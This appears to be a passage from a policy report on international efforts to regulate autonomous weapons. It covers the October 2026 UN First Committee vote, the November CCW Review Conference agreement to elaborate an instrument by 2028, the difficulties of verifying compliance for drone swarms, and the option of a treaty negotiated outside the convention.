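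### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The vote took place in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where no state has a veto. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the resolution, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

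The vote shows broad support but doesn't oblige any state to negotiate. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted a smaller group of 76 states that specifically favoured moving from the expert group's work to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, which is a majority of the parties, but consensus requires every party to agree.

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a new protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a mandate to finish negotiations within one year. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

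Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. China supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position that a French analyst quoted by Excélsior calls calculated ambiguity. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. Ukraine, whose forces have more experience with small drone teams than almost any others, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

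The talks ran through the night and ended early on 21 November. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference's president said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

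Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the group may now write an instrument, whereas before it could only list elements of one, but the United States and Russia can take part in the drafting for two years and still refuse to make the result binding.

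### Checking whether states comply

The December draft left every check to the state that owns the weapon. Each state would carry out its own legal reviews and tests, and set up "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. States could share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. India and the United States have since suggested more exchanges of this kind. These exchanges might build confidence, but each government would still decide what to disclose.

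Swarms would be harder for outside inspectors to check than most weapons. Inspectors can count drones and warheads, but an army can remove an approval prompt from the software after they leave. The capability test would also require inspectors to establish what the swarm could do under every setting. Armies will resist handing over software that would show an enemy how to deceive or jam their drones.

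Evidence from an attack may not show whether the attacker broke a ban on autonomous weapons, because a destroyed truck looks the same whether a swarm or a remote pilot selected it. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers also has no inspectors, but a victim's injury at least points to the kind of weapon used.

Some limits would be easier to check, such as battery life, which restricts how long a drone can hunt, and the number of warheads, which restricts how many attacks a swarm can make. States could let observers watch a test in which someone orders a whole swarm to stop while some of its radio links are down. They could also keep sealed mission records and open them to an agreed investigator after a suspected violation. These measures wouldn't prove that an army had no secret version of the swarm, but they would make some false claims riskier.

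Weak verification is a good reason to write rules that don't depend wholly on hidden software settings. But it doesn't rule out a treaty, because a government that intends to comply would still have to change what it buys and how it trains.

### A treaty outside the convention

If consensus fails again, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, a 2024 article, blames a small group of highly militarised states for repeatedly diluting the CCW's work. A separate conference could decide by majority vote and adopt both of the ICRC's bans without the agreement of Russia or the United States.

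Russia, which can block decisions in the current forum, calls a move to another forum counterproductive. South Africa also opposes the move, even though it wants negotiations. It fears that competing forums would deepen divisions when the talks need to include states with different interests and technology. South Korea and India also worry about fragmentation.

Panama has suggested considering Article 8 of the convention, under which a conference on a proposed protocol can be called if a majority of the parties agree. The 70 parties that want negotiations would be enough. They might still face a demand for consensus once the conference opened, so it would be easier for them to start negotiations this way than to reach an agreement.

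An outside treaty would probably start without the United States, Russia and Israel, all of which have armed forces or companies linked to swarms. It couldn't bind them, and a government at war with one of them might hesitate to accept limits alone. But if members agreed not to supply parts or software for prohibited weapons, non-members' armies would have fewer places to buy cameras, computers and radios. That would require a rule on transfers, like the one the expert group dropped in September.
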